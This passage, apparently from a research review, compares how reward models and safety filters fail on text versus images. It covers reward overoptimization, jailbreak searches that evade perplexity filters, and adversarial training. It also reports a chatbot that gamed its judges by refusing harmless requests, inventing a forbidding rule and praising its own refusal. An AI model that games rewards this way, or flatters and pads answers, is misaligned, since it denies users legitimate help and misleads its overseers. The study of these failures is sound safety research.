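An optimizer could use the string only occasionally, as in the proof. If it did so 1% of the time, the cost would be

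0.01 × (1,339.7 + ln 0.01) = 13.35 nats,

and the average reward would rise by 0.01 × (2.24 − 0.33), or about 0.02. (The paper gives 0.026, but its own formula yields 0.019.) For the same 13.35 nats, one could keep the best of 1.7 million ordinary answers, which would score about five standard deviations above average if the scores are normally distributed. With a penalty, switching to the string altogether would pay only if β were below 1.9 / 1,339.7, or 0.0014. 

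The figure of 10^582 tries applies only to this exact string. Other strings may score just as high, and a sampler needs to find only one of them. The search was also short, and Kwa and colleagues say a stronger one could find heavier tails.

The gibberish of Zhang and colleagues did far better, outscoring even GPT-5's answers by a wide margin. The two studies used different reward models, whose scores have no common scale, and they also searched differently. Zhang and colleagues' attacker learned from hundreds of scored texts at every update, whereas the token search improved a single string by swapping tokens. The attacker's strings were also much longer, at 2,048 tokens, and it trained without a penalty for drifting from its starting model.

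The two results are easier to reconcile when the improbability of the gibberish is measured in nats. At 10 nats per token, a 2,048-token string comes to about 20,000 nats under an ordinary chatbot. The best gibberish scored 26 points higher than GPT-5's answers, so an optimizer with a penalty of β per nat would favor it only if β were below about 0.0013. A determined search finds such strings, but an optimizer penalized for moving away from its starting model gains little by producing them. This protection comes from starting with a model that hardly ever writes gibberish, and has little to do with text being discrete.

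### Failures that cost little

Bad answers can also be fluent, and the starting model may already write them occasionally. Suppose it opens one answer in 20 by flattering the user, and the reward model scores these answers higher because raters enjoyed them. Flattering every user requires a KL divergence of 3 nats from the starting model, the same as keeping the best of about 55 answers. Flattering half of them requires only 0.8 nats, while using Kwa and colleagues' string in one answer out of a hundred requires over 13.

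Length works the same way. Gao and colleagues mention that in other experiments their optimized models wrote very long answers when people would have preferred short ones. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train on human preferences without a separate reward model. It found that models relied more on simple features such as length when they were small or were allowed little KL divergence from the reference model. Correcting for length in the training objective didn't stop overoptimization and may have made it worse.

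A tight KL limit can therefore shift the problem from strange failures to ordinary ones. It rules out gibberish almost completely but does much less to prevent flattery or padding, which readers also find harder to recognise as errors.

### How overoptimization was first measured

Gao and colleagues were the first to carefully measure how true quality changes as a language model is optimized against a reward model. Human ratings at every point would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with this "gold" model and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. Then they optimized a language model against a small reward model and tracked the gold model's scores for its answers.

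The gold score first rose and then fell, while the small model's score kept climbing. With d standing for the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fit the gold score:

- best-of-N: R = d (α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d (α − β ln d)

Here α measures how quickly optimization helps at first, and β measures how quickly the reward model's errors offset that gain. (This β is not the penalty weight.) The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance. If α were 0.6 and β 0.1, the peak would come at d = 3, which is 9 nats or about 22,000 answers. The gain would be gone at d = 6, which is 36 nats or about 10^16 answers. Sampling usually becomes impractical before it erases the gain.

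Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000 (about 10 nats).

Larger reward models had a smaller β, so one could optimize against them for longer. More training data also helped, though reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimization but reached its peak at almost the same KL divergence as a smaller one.

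Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-N for the same improvement, and more KL to overoptimize, so KL isn't directly comparable between the two methods. Some of the changes reinforcement learning makes to the policy don't affect the score, while a small, well-aimed change can affect it a lot. When Gao and colleagues compared the methods by the small reward model's score instead, the results were much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached the higher peak.

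"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" found that a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping training early, because the gold score depended only on how far the model had moved, with or without the penalty. The paper warns that this result may depend on the training settings. Retraining the reward model on fresh answers looked more useful. If a developer retrains it k times along the way, the paper's formula predicts a gain of βd ln k, assuming that α and β stay the same each time.

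The theory doesn't explain this decline, since Kwa and colleagues found light-tailed scores, and light-tailed errors shouldn't cause a decline if they are independent. They think the errors aren't independent, and that answers the reward model greatly overrates tend to have features that make them worse, as padding would. Gao and colleagues similarly suggest that optimization leads to answers unlike those in the training data, and that in these answers a feature such as length no longer indicates quality.

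The gold model stands in for the raters, so the experiment can't detect the raters' own errors. If people reward flattery, a gold model trained on their choices will too, and the gold score will go up as the chatbot learns to flatter.

### Newer measurements

The models in that study belong to the GPT-3 generation. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion. They wanted to know how far one can optimize with a given amount of preference data, and they proved a limit for a simplified case in which the quality of answers is normally distributed:

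gain ≤ σ √( 2 · min{ K, ln(1 + 2pM) } )

Here σ is the standard deviation of quality, K the KL divergence in nats, M the number of comparisons, and p the chance that an answer from the training data suits a given prompt. The formula combines two limits. First, moving K nats can raise average quality by at most √(2K) standard deviations, even with perfect knowledge. Second, M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, so the data can't be used to identify anything better than the best of those. With 300,000 comparisons and a p of one in 1,000, the second limit applies from 6.4 nats, and any further movement is wasted or harmful.

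Aouad and colleagues varied the amount of data, M, from 600 to 300,000 and drew 8,192 answers to each of 128 test prompts. The highest gold score that best-of-N reached rose linearly with √(ln M). This growth is slow because √(ln M) only goes from 2.5 to 3.6 as the data increases 500-fold. A fit to ln M was almost as good for the smallest reward model, so the square-root form is less certain than the slow growth. The other optimizer, an idealised form of penalised reinforcement learning, reweighted the same answers. Because both optimizers used only these 8,192 answers per prompt, neither could move more than about 9 nats from the starting model.

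At such distances, real damage seems uncommon. Gui and colleagues tested best-of-N on tasks where software can check the answer, so they needed no gold model. Across 65 combinations of task and reward model, with 32 answers per prompt (2.5 nats), declines were rare and all occurred in code generation. They also drew 256 answers per problem (4.5 nats) on two sets of mathematics problems and scored them with four reward models. No reward model that was given both question and answer produced a clear decline. With one that was given only the answers, accuracy on the harder set peaked at N = 4 and was six percentage points lower at N = 256.

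Gui and colleagues add that no sample can show what happens at a much larger N. Best-of-N draws mainly on the top 1/N of the scores, so a flaw confined to the top thousandth has almost no effect until N approaches 1,000. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) likewise divides best-of-N into an early phase, where the score is a good guide, and a later phase, where N is large enough for the samples to include atypical answers that the reward model scores incorrectly.

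Reinforcement learning without a KL penalty goes much further. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained three chatbots with 4 to 8 billion parameters for up to 1,200 steps. The scores came from judges, which were language models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters trained to imitate a gold judge, gpt-oss-120b. Most of the chatbots eventually got the highest possible score from their own judge. But whenever that judge scored without reasoning first, the gold judge's score had dropped badly by the end of training. With larger judges, the gold judge's score peaked higher and dropped later. Adding a KL penalty didn't prevent the drop, which fits what Gao and colleagues had found.

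Judges that reasoned before scoring did not solve the problem, although the gold judge's scores kept rising too. When Liu and colleagues read the answers, they found that the most successful chatbot had learned to refuse harmless requests, make up a rule that forbade them, and add a note praising its own refusal. This trick also fooled the gold judge, which had not supplied the chatbot's rewards, though the researchers had used its scores and written reasoning to train the smaller judges. The trick still worked after they rewrote the gold judge's instructions to warn of it. It also worked on GPT-4.1, which preferred the chatbot's creative writing to that of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time.

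The trick appeared only after a long period of slow progress, when scores began to climb quickly between steps 700 and 1,000. Best-of-N sampling would probably never have found it, since the starting model doesn't write such answers. Training could reach it in stages, perhaps because the model already refused some requests. The resulting answers are in readable English, and any person would reject them at once.

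Ordinary tests of the judges did not predict the usual collapse in the gold score. A 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning, given written criteria, agreed with the gold judge on held-out answers slightly more than an 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge did (89.7 against 89.3, where 100 is perfect agreement), but only the non-reasoning judge led to the collapse.

### Gradients straight through an image reward model

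Many image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until a picture appears. *DiffExp* (2025) describes two ways to train one on a reward. Reinforcement learning treats each step as an action and uses only the final score. Direct reward backpropagation computes the gradient of the score with respect to the pixels and passes it back through the steps to the generator's parameters. A language model can't be trained the second way without some approximation, because the choice of a token has no gradient.

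The same formulas for nats apply to pictures. *GARDO*'s formula for the ideal penalised model describes image generators, and *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) extends the limit on best-of-N to continuous outputs, as Beirami and colleagues note. But the same number of nats can change a picture and a text in different ways. Suppose a generator's output varies randomly and independently in each of 150,528 pixel values, and the score is a sum of those values with weights of equal size. Shifting every value by 1% of its standard deviation, in the direction that raises the score, is a change of about 8 nats and raises the score by four of its own standard deviations. Choosing the best of 8,192 pictures is also a change of about 8 nats and raises the score nearly as much. The shift is far too small to see, so all of the gain is error, whereas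 the best of 8,192 texts differs from the others in ways that a reader can judge.

The two training methods also differ in how quickly they can find that shift. The gradient gives its direction after one backward pass, while reinforcement learning has to estimate it by comparing the scores of randomly varying pictures. In the same simple model, a step in the direction estimated from 1,000 scored pictures raises the score only about 8% as much as an equal step along the true gradient. So overoptimization should appear much sooner with direct gradients than with reinforcement learning on the same reward. It is hard to predict how much sooner, because a real generator can't produce every pattern of pixels, and its parameters may make some useful directions easy to find.

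Reinforcement learning does eventually reach these failures, and *GARDO* is about preventing this kind of reward hacking in image generators. In training with direct gradients, the risk seems greatest near the end of generation, when the generator settles the fine detail. *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference* (2025) notes that earlier methods of this kind trained only the late steps. Its method trains all the steps and gives the later ones less weight, which reduces reward hacking in those later steps.

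## What discrete inputs offer the defender

A defender can write down exactly which changes an attacker may make to a text, such as a few substitutes for each word, but can't list every slightly altered version of a photograph. This makes some defences possible for text that have no good equivalent for images, including proofs that a whole class of edits can't change a verdict.

### Proving that no allowed swap works

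The simplest proof would be to test every altered text. This works for very short texts, but the number of altered texts grows exponentially with length, as it does for an attacker who tries every combination of synonyms. The table assumes eight substitutes per word.

| Replaceable words | Versions | Time to score them all at a million per second |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59,049 | 0.06 seconds |
| 10 | 3.5 billion | 58 minutes |
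| 20 | 1.2 × 10^19 | 385,000 years |

Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, allowed up to eight substitutes per word, which gave the median film review 10^31 possible versions. They covered all of these at once with interval bound propagation, a method from image research. For each word position, the method computes the lowest and highest value that each number in the embedding takes among the allowed words. It then computes, layer by layer, how low and how high each number inside the network could go. If the worst possible final score still gives the correct classification, no combination of allowed swaps can change it.

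The bounds can be too pessimistic. Suppose the embeddings of "best", "better" and "finest" are (3, 1), (2, 0) and (4, 2), and the score is the first number minus the second. All three words score 2. But the method keeps only the range of each number, 2 to 4 and 0 to 2, which allows any score from 0 to 4. If a positive verdict requires a score above 1, the proof fails even though swapping these words never changes the score.

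Jia and colleagues therefore trained the network to do well on its worst-case bounds as well as on unaltered reviews. The best network was provably right on every allowed version of 74.2% of the reviews. A search for errors found none on 75.0%, so at most 0.8% of the reviews were ones the network always got right but couldn't be proved to. The same search found no errors on only 7.9% of reviews for an ordinary network. Checking the proofs for 1,000 reviews took 5 seconds, while the search took over three hours. The training lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews from 89% to 81%.

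*Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019) applied interval bound propagation to swapped characters as well as synonyms. But the bounds loosen exponentially as networks get deeper, and *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that the bounds are unusable for BERT.

The proof is also only as good as the list of substitutes. With a list as poor as those Chiang and Lee examined, some of the insensitivity the proof guaranteed would be to real differences in meaning.

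### Guarantees for large language models

For larger models, researchers use randomized smoothing, which treats the model as a black box. The defender makes many noisy copies of a text, runs the model on each and averages the results. Suppose the model is a detector of harmful requests, the noise hides each token with probability β, and the detector flags a share p of the noisy copies. If an attacker changes d tokens, the noise hides all of them with probability β^d, and the original and altered texts then look identical. In the worst case, the detector fails on every copy in which a changed token is visible, so

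share flagged after the attack ≥ p − (1 − β^d).

With β = 0.1 and a perfect p of 1, the guaranteed share of flagged copies is only 10% for one changed token, 1% for two and 0.01% for four. The guarantee is therefore useful only if a share that small is enough to reject the request.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, set that share at 4.6 × 10^−5, or about one copy in 22,000, after checking the threshold on harmless prompts. They tested 50 harmful requests, using a million noisy copies of each. When they randomly replaced tokens instead of hiding them, they could guarantee that a detector based on GPT-4o would still catch a request after an average of 2.02 token changes. In a separate test, where the attacker could change only the later part of a padded request, the average was 6.41 for a Llama 3 8B detector. When they raised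 the threshold to 10%, the average guarantee fell to zero in the settings they checked.

A guarantee covering two token changes is stronger than it sounds, because a short request may stop being harmful after three. Chen, Wei and colleagues estimated by hand how many changes each request could always undergo without losing its harmful meaning. The average was 2.12. The guarantee falls further short for long texts. When they repeated each request five times, the estimate rose to 14.6, but the guarantee for Llama 3 8B stayed below 7. Chatbot answers are often even longer, and the successful attacks on reward models by Tamber and colleagues averaged 45 steps or more, far outside any of these guarantees.

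### Rejecting improbable text

Token searches usually produce gibberish, which a language model can recognise by its low probability. The standard measure is perplexity, whose logarithm is the average negative log-probability per token, in nats. The high-scoring string that Kwa and colleagues found averaged about 10 nats per token, while ordinary prose is closer to 2.

Jain and colleagues tested two such filters in 2023. One rejected a prompt if its average was higher than that of any prompt in a set of plainly worded harmful requests, and the other applied the same rule to each stretch of ten tokens. Together they caught nearly every string that GCG produced. The first filter also rejected about 6% of ordinary instructions, and the second about 9%. When the researchers changed the search to prefer fluent text, its strings nearly always passed the first filter but passed the second only about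 20% of the time.

They warned that better searches might change this, and Chen, Wei and colleagues built one. It tests each candidate on the whole system, including the filter. Against Llama 3 8B behind a perplexity filter, it succeeded on 99.3% of requests, counting any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success. In shorter runs, it succeeded 88% of the time, compared with 8% for a version that searched without the filter. The filter still stopped 70% to 100% of strings found by attacking three chatbots without it. So the filter works much better when the attacker can't test strings against it during the search. A language model in reinforcement learning does train against the filter if the developer builds it into the reward.

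Fluent attacks don't need to be designed to evade a perplexity filter. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) tested one at five thresholds on 3,000 records of fluently worded attacks, and it flagged none of them, including the 346 that succeeded. Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that these filters work extremely well on unreadable strings but poorly on readable ones. It adds that code, web addresses and mathematics are naturally improbable, so a filter may reject them by mistake.

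People may not notice fluent attacks on value models either. In *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an attacker learned to write instructions that made a chatbot's answers score higher with language model judges. Human annotators marked 14% of these answers as attacked, compared with 12% of ordinary ones. The made-up refusals in Liu and colleagues' experiment were also in plain English, so a perplexity filter would probably have let them through.

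### One score for every spelling

Normalization, the usual remedy for look-alike letters and invisible characters, guarantees without any training that all texts with the same standard form get exactly the same score. It works because characters form clear groups. The Cyrillic "а" belongs with the Latin "a", and there is nothing halfway between "a" and "b". Rounding pixel values doesn't protect an image in this way, because a value just below a rounding boundary can cross it in one step.

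Synonyms have the same problem as pixels. Jia and colleagues considered giving all neighbouring words the same embedding, which would have made the model immune to the word swaps they studied. But a chain of neighbours that starts with "good", "decent" and "passable" can eventually reach "bad". In their vocabulary of 50,000 words, 19,122 would have shared one embedding, including "good", "excellent", "bad" and "terrible".

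Jain and colleagues tried two looser forms of normalization against GCG strings. In one, ChatGPT paraphrased each prompt before the target chatbot read it. The attack's success rate on Vicuna fell from 79% to 5%, the same as for harmful requests with no attack, but the quality of answers to ordinary prompts dropped by 10% to 15%. An attacker with full access could get round this defence, since the researchers found a prompt that made another paraphrasing model reproduce an attack string exactly. Paraphrasing suits a value model less well than a chatbot, because the model then scores the paraphrase, which may have lost the original's mistakes or good wording.

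The other form splits tokens at random into smaller pieces, such as "study" and "ing" for "studying". This reduced the success rate on Vicuna only to 52%, and raised the share of plain harmful requests that Vicuna answered from 6% to 11%.

### Training on points between words

Adversarial training needs a steady supply of new attacks, and token searches are slow. *MixAT* (2025) reports that one method that trains on GCG strings takes over 100 processor-hours for a model with 7 billion parameters, so developers often attack the embeddings instead. For each harmful request, a few steps of projected gradient descent shift the embeddings, within a limit ε, to make a harmful reply more likely. The developer then trains the chatbot to refuse the shifted request, and also trains it on ordinary conversations so that it stays useful. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for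 LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026) reports training times of 13 to 16 minutes for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

These shifted embeddings generally correspond to no text, so it isn't obvious that the training should help against real attacks. Fu and Wang give a theoretical reason why it might. For a simplified transformer, they prove an upper limit on the error an attacker can cause by changing its inputs. The limit contains the factor 1 / (s⁴ + ε⁴), where s is a property of the embedding table, so training with a larger ε lowers it. However, the inputs in their proof are real numbers that the attacker can shift slightly, so the proof links two kinds of continuous attack and doesn't cover the step from embeddings to tokens.

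Experiments show that some protection carries over. Three studies, including *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026), trained 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models in this way. The table gives attack success rates before and after training. In the PAIR attack, another language model keeps rewording the request until the chatbot complies.

| Study | GCG strings | Rewording with PAIR |
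|---|---|---|
| *MixAT* | 47.5% → 7.5% | 67.5% → 70.0% |
| Hu and colleagues | 39% → 4% | 30% → 13% |
| Fu and Wang | 11.2% → 3.4% | 41.8% → 5.0% |

All three found much better resistance to token strings but disagree about rewording, perhaps because they trained and attacked the models differently. Hu and colleagues also used a stronger fluent attack. It uses a language model that can fill in text in any order to start from a harmful reply and write requests likely to lead to it. The attack's success rate fell only from 98% to 88%. They argue that training on shifted embeddings protects the area around the requests in the training data, but many harmful requests in natural language fall outside that area.

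Both *MixAT* and Hu and colleagues therefore add real text to the training and shift the embeddings of that text too. *MixAT* uses reworded requests. On Zephyr-7B, at least one attack worked on 15.0% of requests, compared with 67.5% after training on shifted embeddings alone. Hu and colleagues add requests written by the same kind of model as their fluent attack uses, which reduced that attack's success rate to 32%. This test favours their method, since the attack resembles the training data. Adding the requests without the shifts reduced the fluent attack's success rate further, to 23%, but an attack that makes random changes to the text then succeeded 88% of the time.

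*On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2022) also found that training models on quick, unrealistic attacks sometimes protects them from realistic ones. This training protected a detector of malicious network traffic, gave text classifiers limited protection and did little for malware detectors. It worked when the unrealistic attacks moved the model's internal state in the same direction as the realistic attacks, and about as far.

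Some of the chatbots' robustness may come from becoming less useful. Fu and Wang compared the chatbots' answers to ordinary prompts with an older model's. Mistral-7B won 91% of the comparisons before training and 16% afterwards, while the success rate of GCG strings fell from 74.6% to 7.4%. Qwen2.5-7B's win rate fell only from 91% to 77%, while its GCG rate fell from 71.2% to 20.6%. Their own variant of the training, which also evens out the embedding table, kept Vicuna's win rate at 65% instead of 37% with only slightly less robustness.

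The same kind of training barely protected the reward models of Tamber and colleagues. They used a single gradient step per example and a very large search budget, which may explain part of the difference. The task is also harder, because a reward model has to keep ranking answers correctly, whereas a chatbot can learn to refuse anything that looks like a harmful request.

### An optimizer without a starting text

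Most of these defences need a starting text and a list or limit that defines a set of allowed changes. The correct verdict has to stay the same, or nearly so, across that set. Reinforcement learning has no such set, because the language model can put any token in any position. Suppose a developer computed interval bounds for a reward model with the whole vocabulary allowed at each of 100 positions. The allowed texts would include both excellent and terrible answers, so the highest possible score ought to be high. Even perfectly tight bounds would not show whether a terrible answer could reach that score. To rule that out, the developer would need bounds for the bad answers alone, which requires a way to tell which answers are bad.

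A perplexity filter and the KL penalty both discourage improbable text, and neither needs a starting text. But they only keep the optimizer to text to which a language model assigns high probability. At 3 bits per token, about 2^300, or 10^90, answers of 100 tokens still remain, and the filter doesn't separate the good ones from the bad.

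## What the comparison implies for learned models of human values

These defences still rely on the value model to distinguish good answers from bad ones. People who study the risks of advanced AI have long disagreed about whether a model trained on human data could do this well enough to guide a very capable optimizer. Much of their evidence comes from images, and many of their examples involve agents that choose plans rather than chatbots that write answers.

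### Faces with nothing left out

In 2009 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, argued that human value is fragile. If a programmer leaves one part out of a description of what people want, a machine that pursues the rest may create a world nobody would want. In his example, an AI with no equivalent of boredom might fill the future with a single perfect moment, repeated endlessly.

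Katja Grace disputes this in AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). She points out that human faces are fragile by the same reasoning, since a face without a nose looks badly wrong. Children drawing from memory may leave out the nose, but models trained on photographs hardly ever do, and almost none of the generated portraits on a website Grace cites had an obviously abnormal shape. Likewise, someone who writes down human values from memory may forget boredom, but a model that learns them from data probably won't.

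For Grace, the remaining question is how far the values an AI learns are from human values. People's values also differ from one another, perhaps even after long reflection, so this distance need not be zero for the outcome to be acceptable. More data reduces the distance, but it could still be too large if there are too few examples or if training produces a system that only pretends to have the intended values. Grace finds it plausible that the distance is very small if developers avoid that kind of pretence.

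Examples from text support the point about missing parts as well as faces do. In *Ironing Out the Squiggles* (2024), Zack M. Davis notes that language models put English adjectives in the usual order, with size before colour, though nobody programmed the rule. Delphi's verdicts also reflected many details that a hand-written list of moral rules would miss. But a small d on typical cases doesn't limit the error on unusual ones, as the network trained on two spheres showed.

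### Typical essays and the highest-scoring essay

Davis agrees that trained models are less likely to leave something out. He worries about using a function that is right on almost all natural inputs to guide an enormous search for unnatural ones. People don't use face generators this way. A generator produces pictures that resemble its training photographs, not the picture that looks most like a face. To get that picture, one would adjust the pixels to maximize a face classifier's score, and the result might not look like a person at all. A planner or a reinforcement-learning run uses a value model the way this search uses the classifier.

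Critics of Grace's analogy make the same point about essays. A model that writes typical essays can't necessarily identify an excellent one, and an optimizer searching for the best essay needs a measure of quality that stays reliable during the search. Choosing the most probable text doesn't work either, because language models tend to give the highest probability to a single word, or one word repeated.

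Her defenders reply that developers can combine the two abilities. Some image generators learn what pictures look like and use a separate score to steer toward what the user wants. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty does much the same for text. The critics answer that this method gives up some quality to keep the output typical, and that it works for faces because faces are common in the training data. One critic predicts that if a generator had trained on every kind of picture except faces, using a classifier to steer it toward faces would produce nightmarish results or fail.

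A discussion below Davis's essay gives the example of a video game in which only one in 10^100 random sequences of button presses gets past the first boss. In theory, someone could optimize by learning how sequences relate to scores, then sampling only sequences with high scores. But a million random sequences would almost certainly include no success, so a model trained on them would have no examples of success. Restricting the output to successful sequences means moving 230 nats from the training data, while choosing the best of a million samples moves about 13.

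Another participant pointed out that image generators already produce scenes that can't have been in their training data, so this kind of sampling does go beyond the examples, though how far is an empirical question. However far it goes, the difference between generating typical cases and scoring extreme ones applies to button presses and words as much as to pixels.

### What Yudkowsky and Christiano expected

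Davis quotes a 2018 exchange between Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. Yudkowsky expected ordinary training to leave "weird squiggles" in the function a network learns, meaning unusual inputs that look typical by the standards of the training data but get the wrong label. He doubted that, by the time people tried to build human-level AI, anyone would have a competitive training method that left no squiggles a powerful intelligence could find. He wrote that more computing power alone would not remove them.

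Christiano thought a network would need more capacity, and so more data, to correctly classify every perturbation of a natural image than to classify most of them. He expected adversarial training to work with enough of both, and he asked whether Yudkowsky wanted to predict the opposite.

The two predictions are compatible, because Christiano meant perturbations of natural images and Yudkowsky meant anything a powerful intelligence could find. The evidence since then on small perturbations favours Christiano, though it is incomplete. Hardened image models have become much more accurate under attack, and attacks on them often change what people see too. Yudkowsky's prediction has held up better when the search is unrestricted. Reznik and colleagues easily found pictures on which the best hardened models confidently disagreed, and KataGo kept losing to new variants of an attack after nine rounds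 of defence. Neither result refutes Christiano, since more capacity and data might still be enough.

A reader of Davis's essay objected that adversarial training requires a rule for what the attacker may do and a correct label for every attacked input. For images, the rule can be that the attacker may change a photograph only slightly, so the altered image keeps the original label. An AI that can choose any plan has no such limit. Asking people to judge each strange situation would be slow, and their judgments might be wrong. The objection is stronger for text, which has no comparable measure of distance.

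Another reader doubted that the important categories have smooth boundaries. For instance, a tiny detail can determine whether a business plan turns a profit. Davis replied that some function from plans to profits exists, and that the difficulty is in the tools used to approximate it. Both points matter for a value model that reads text. The correct score drops suddenly when "prescribed" becomes "forbade", so training that only smooths the scores would introduce new errors.

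### Whether the story is the same for text

In an essay about image classifiers, Davis says in a footnote that the story for other kinds of input will be "much the same". Davis is right about whether failures exist, since searches have found many bad answers, including pure gibberish, that reward models score above good ones.

The comparison with continuous inputs is less accurate about how an attacker finds adversarial text for a value model. A gradient step in embedding space rarely ends on a token, and choosing tokens gives an attacker far less control than setting embeddings.

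The footnote is least reliable about the remedy, since training on slightly shifted embeddings barely protected the reward models of Tamber and colleagues. Davis is optimistic because of an experiment by Gaziv and colleagues, which also used images. In a text version, researchers would optimize answers against a hardened reward model and ask people whether they liked the results better. Tamber and colleagues came fairly close when they trained chatbots against hardened reward models and found a small improvement, but a language model judged the answers.

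### The argument that text is safer

Someone who thinks that discrete inputs protect a value model could argue as follows:

1. Finding a value model's failures takes more search in text than in images.
2. People can see that something is wrong with a text that fools the model.
3. Optimizers therefore find fewer failures in text, and people catch those that they do find.
4. So a learned model of human values is safer to optimize if it reads text.

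| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Search is harder | A GCG run takes thousands of times as much computation as an image attack. A developer can train an image generator directly on the score's gradient, but not a language model. | Crude edits fooled a reward model almost as often as edits guided by the gradient. Reinforcement learning doesn't need a gradient with respect to the text. |
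| Bad texts are visible | Readers notice many word swaps, and anyone can recognise gibberish. | Nobody reads most of the answers in a training run. Readers may enjoy flattery and accept padding. |
| Optimizers find fewer failures, and people catch them | Best-of-N sampling rarely did harm with 32 answers per prompt. | Most attacks on reward models succeeded. Long training runs found tricks that also fooled stronger judges. |

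The claim about search is true for methods that start from a gradient. The claim about visibility is true when a person reads the text and the failure isn't something people like.

Optimization may still be unsafe, because an optimizer needs to reach only one type of bad answer that scores above the good ones. A tenfold drop in the number of failures may therefore make no difference. Sampling seldom does harm, mainly because the starting model rarely writes gibberish, just as a good image generator rarely produces static.

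The argument is strongest when the attacker, like the student with the automatic grader, must edit an existing text with a modest amount of search and produce a result that an attentive reader would accept.

Discrete inputs are also already part of the wider dispute. The search that Yudkowsky and others worry about is often a search over plans, as in Go. A plan is a series of discrete choices, and ten options at each of 100 steps give 10^100 possible plans.

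### Agents that don't look for the highest grade

Some researchers think it is a mistake to seek a robust value model. Alex Turner, who works on AI alignment, argued in 2022 that developers shouldn't build an agent that aims to find the plan a grader rates highest. Such an agent has a reason to look for the grader's errors, and Turner doubts that any grader could be right about every possible plan. He expects the same problem with simple goals, such as making diamonds or planting flowers, so he blames the design rather than the complexity of human values.

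His main illustration is a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. In one version the boy wants to do whatever she would rate as hard work, and in the other he wants to work hard. At first both boys study. Then the boy who cares about ratings notices that his mother has a crush on the gym teacher and rates plans a little higher if they involve the teacher, so he spends more time near the teacher and less on his work. If he became clever enough, he might find meaningless scribbles that would make his model of his mother return a rating of ten million instead of the usual eight or nine. The boy who wants to work hard has no reason to look for such scribbles.

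Turner connects this with the optimizer's curse, which is that the highest-rated of many options is probably overrated. Suppose all the options are equally good and the rating errors follow a normal distribution. The highest-rated of three is then overrated by 0.85 standard deviations on average, the highest-rated of a thousand by 3.2, and the highest-rated of a million by 4.9. Turner accepts that the curse is mild for a person who compares three research projects. If the errors are normal and the options are random, the curse grows slowly even up to a million options. The damage can be far greater if the errors have heavy tails, or if the search uses earlier scores to find larger errors, as the search for gibberish did.

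Turner instead describes values as influences on an agent's decisions, and these influences don't have to be right for every input. For example, one student may care a little more about grades and another about learning, and both may still do well. An agent that wants diamonds and can think about its own reasoning also has a reason to avoid plans that would fool it, because those plans yield fewer diamonds.

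Critics reply that any agent that plans must generate options and rate them. If it picks the option with the highest rating, it will end up searching for errors in its own values, whatever the designer intended. New circumstances will also reveal errors that training never corrected. Turner's defenders answer that a reflective agent chooses what to think about as well as what to do. They say training gave it reasons to think about geology but none to look for loopholes in its idea of a diamond. The critics respond that the agent still needs a reliable way to tell which of its past plans really worked.

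KataGo gets stronger when it looks further ahead, which is some evidence that a search over learned values doesn't have to end in nonsense. It fell into the ring attack only when an opponent trained for the purpose led it there, which fits Turner's view that a planner doesn't automatically seek out its own worst errors. However, Go is an easy test because the final score corrects the value model during training.

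Turner's argument is only about what the trained agent is trying to do, so it applies equally to discrete and continuous inputs. He doesn't object to using a grader during training. But reinforcement learning can exploit a reward model's errors even if the language model isn't aiming for a high score, because the update rule reinforces whatever scored well. A developer who accepts Turner's view therefore still needs a reward model that is reliable on the answers the language model will produce during training, though not on every possible string.

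### Planning for graders that fail

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research nonprofit FAR AI, assumes that the grader will have exploitable errors. Its authors know of no machine-learning system for a non-trivial task that has withstood a well-resourced attack. They distinguish a main system, which acts in the world, from helper systems, such as reward models, which train or check it. They mainly worry that the main system will exploit a helper's errors and end up with the wrong goals.

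They use their own judgment to rate several approaches on the main system's ability and incentive to exploit its helper.

| Approach | Ability to exploit | Incentive to exploit | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a learned reward | Medium | High | High |
| Human oversight with AI assistance | Medium | High | High |
| Imitation of human demonstrations | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
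| Imitation, then repeated improvement by consulting copies of the model | High | Low | Medium |
| Tools that only audit the finished system | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

Reinforcement learning gets the worst rating because its whole objective is to raise the helper's score, whereas imitation only rewards matching the demonstrations. Text input wouldn't change the main system's incentive to exploit its helper, but it could reduce its ability to do so, as could limits on the main system's computing power and its knowledge of the helper.

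The preferred methods still work when some helpers fail. Developers could let the main system query only the helpers needed for training, and use several independent checks. They could also periodically reset the main system to an earlier version and retrain it with the current overseer. The overseer would then only have to avoid falling for the same trick repeatedly.

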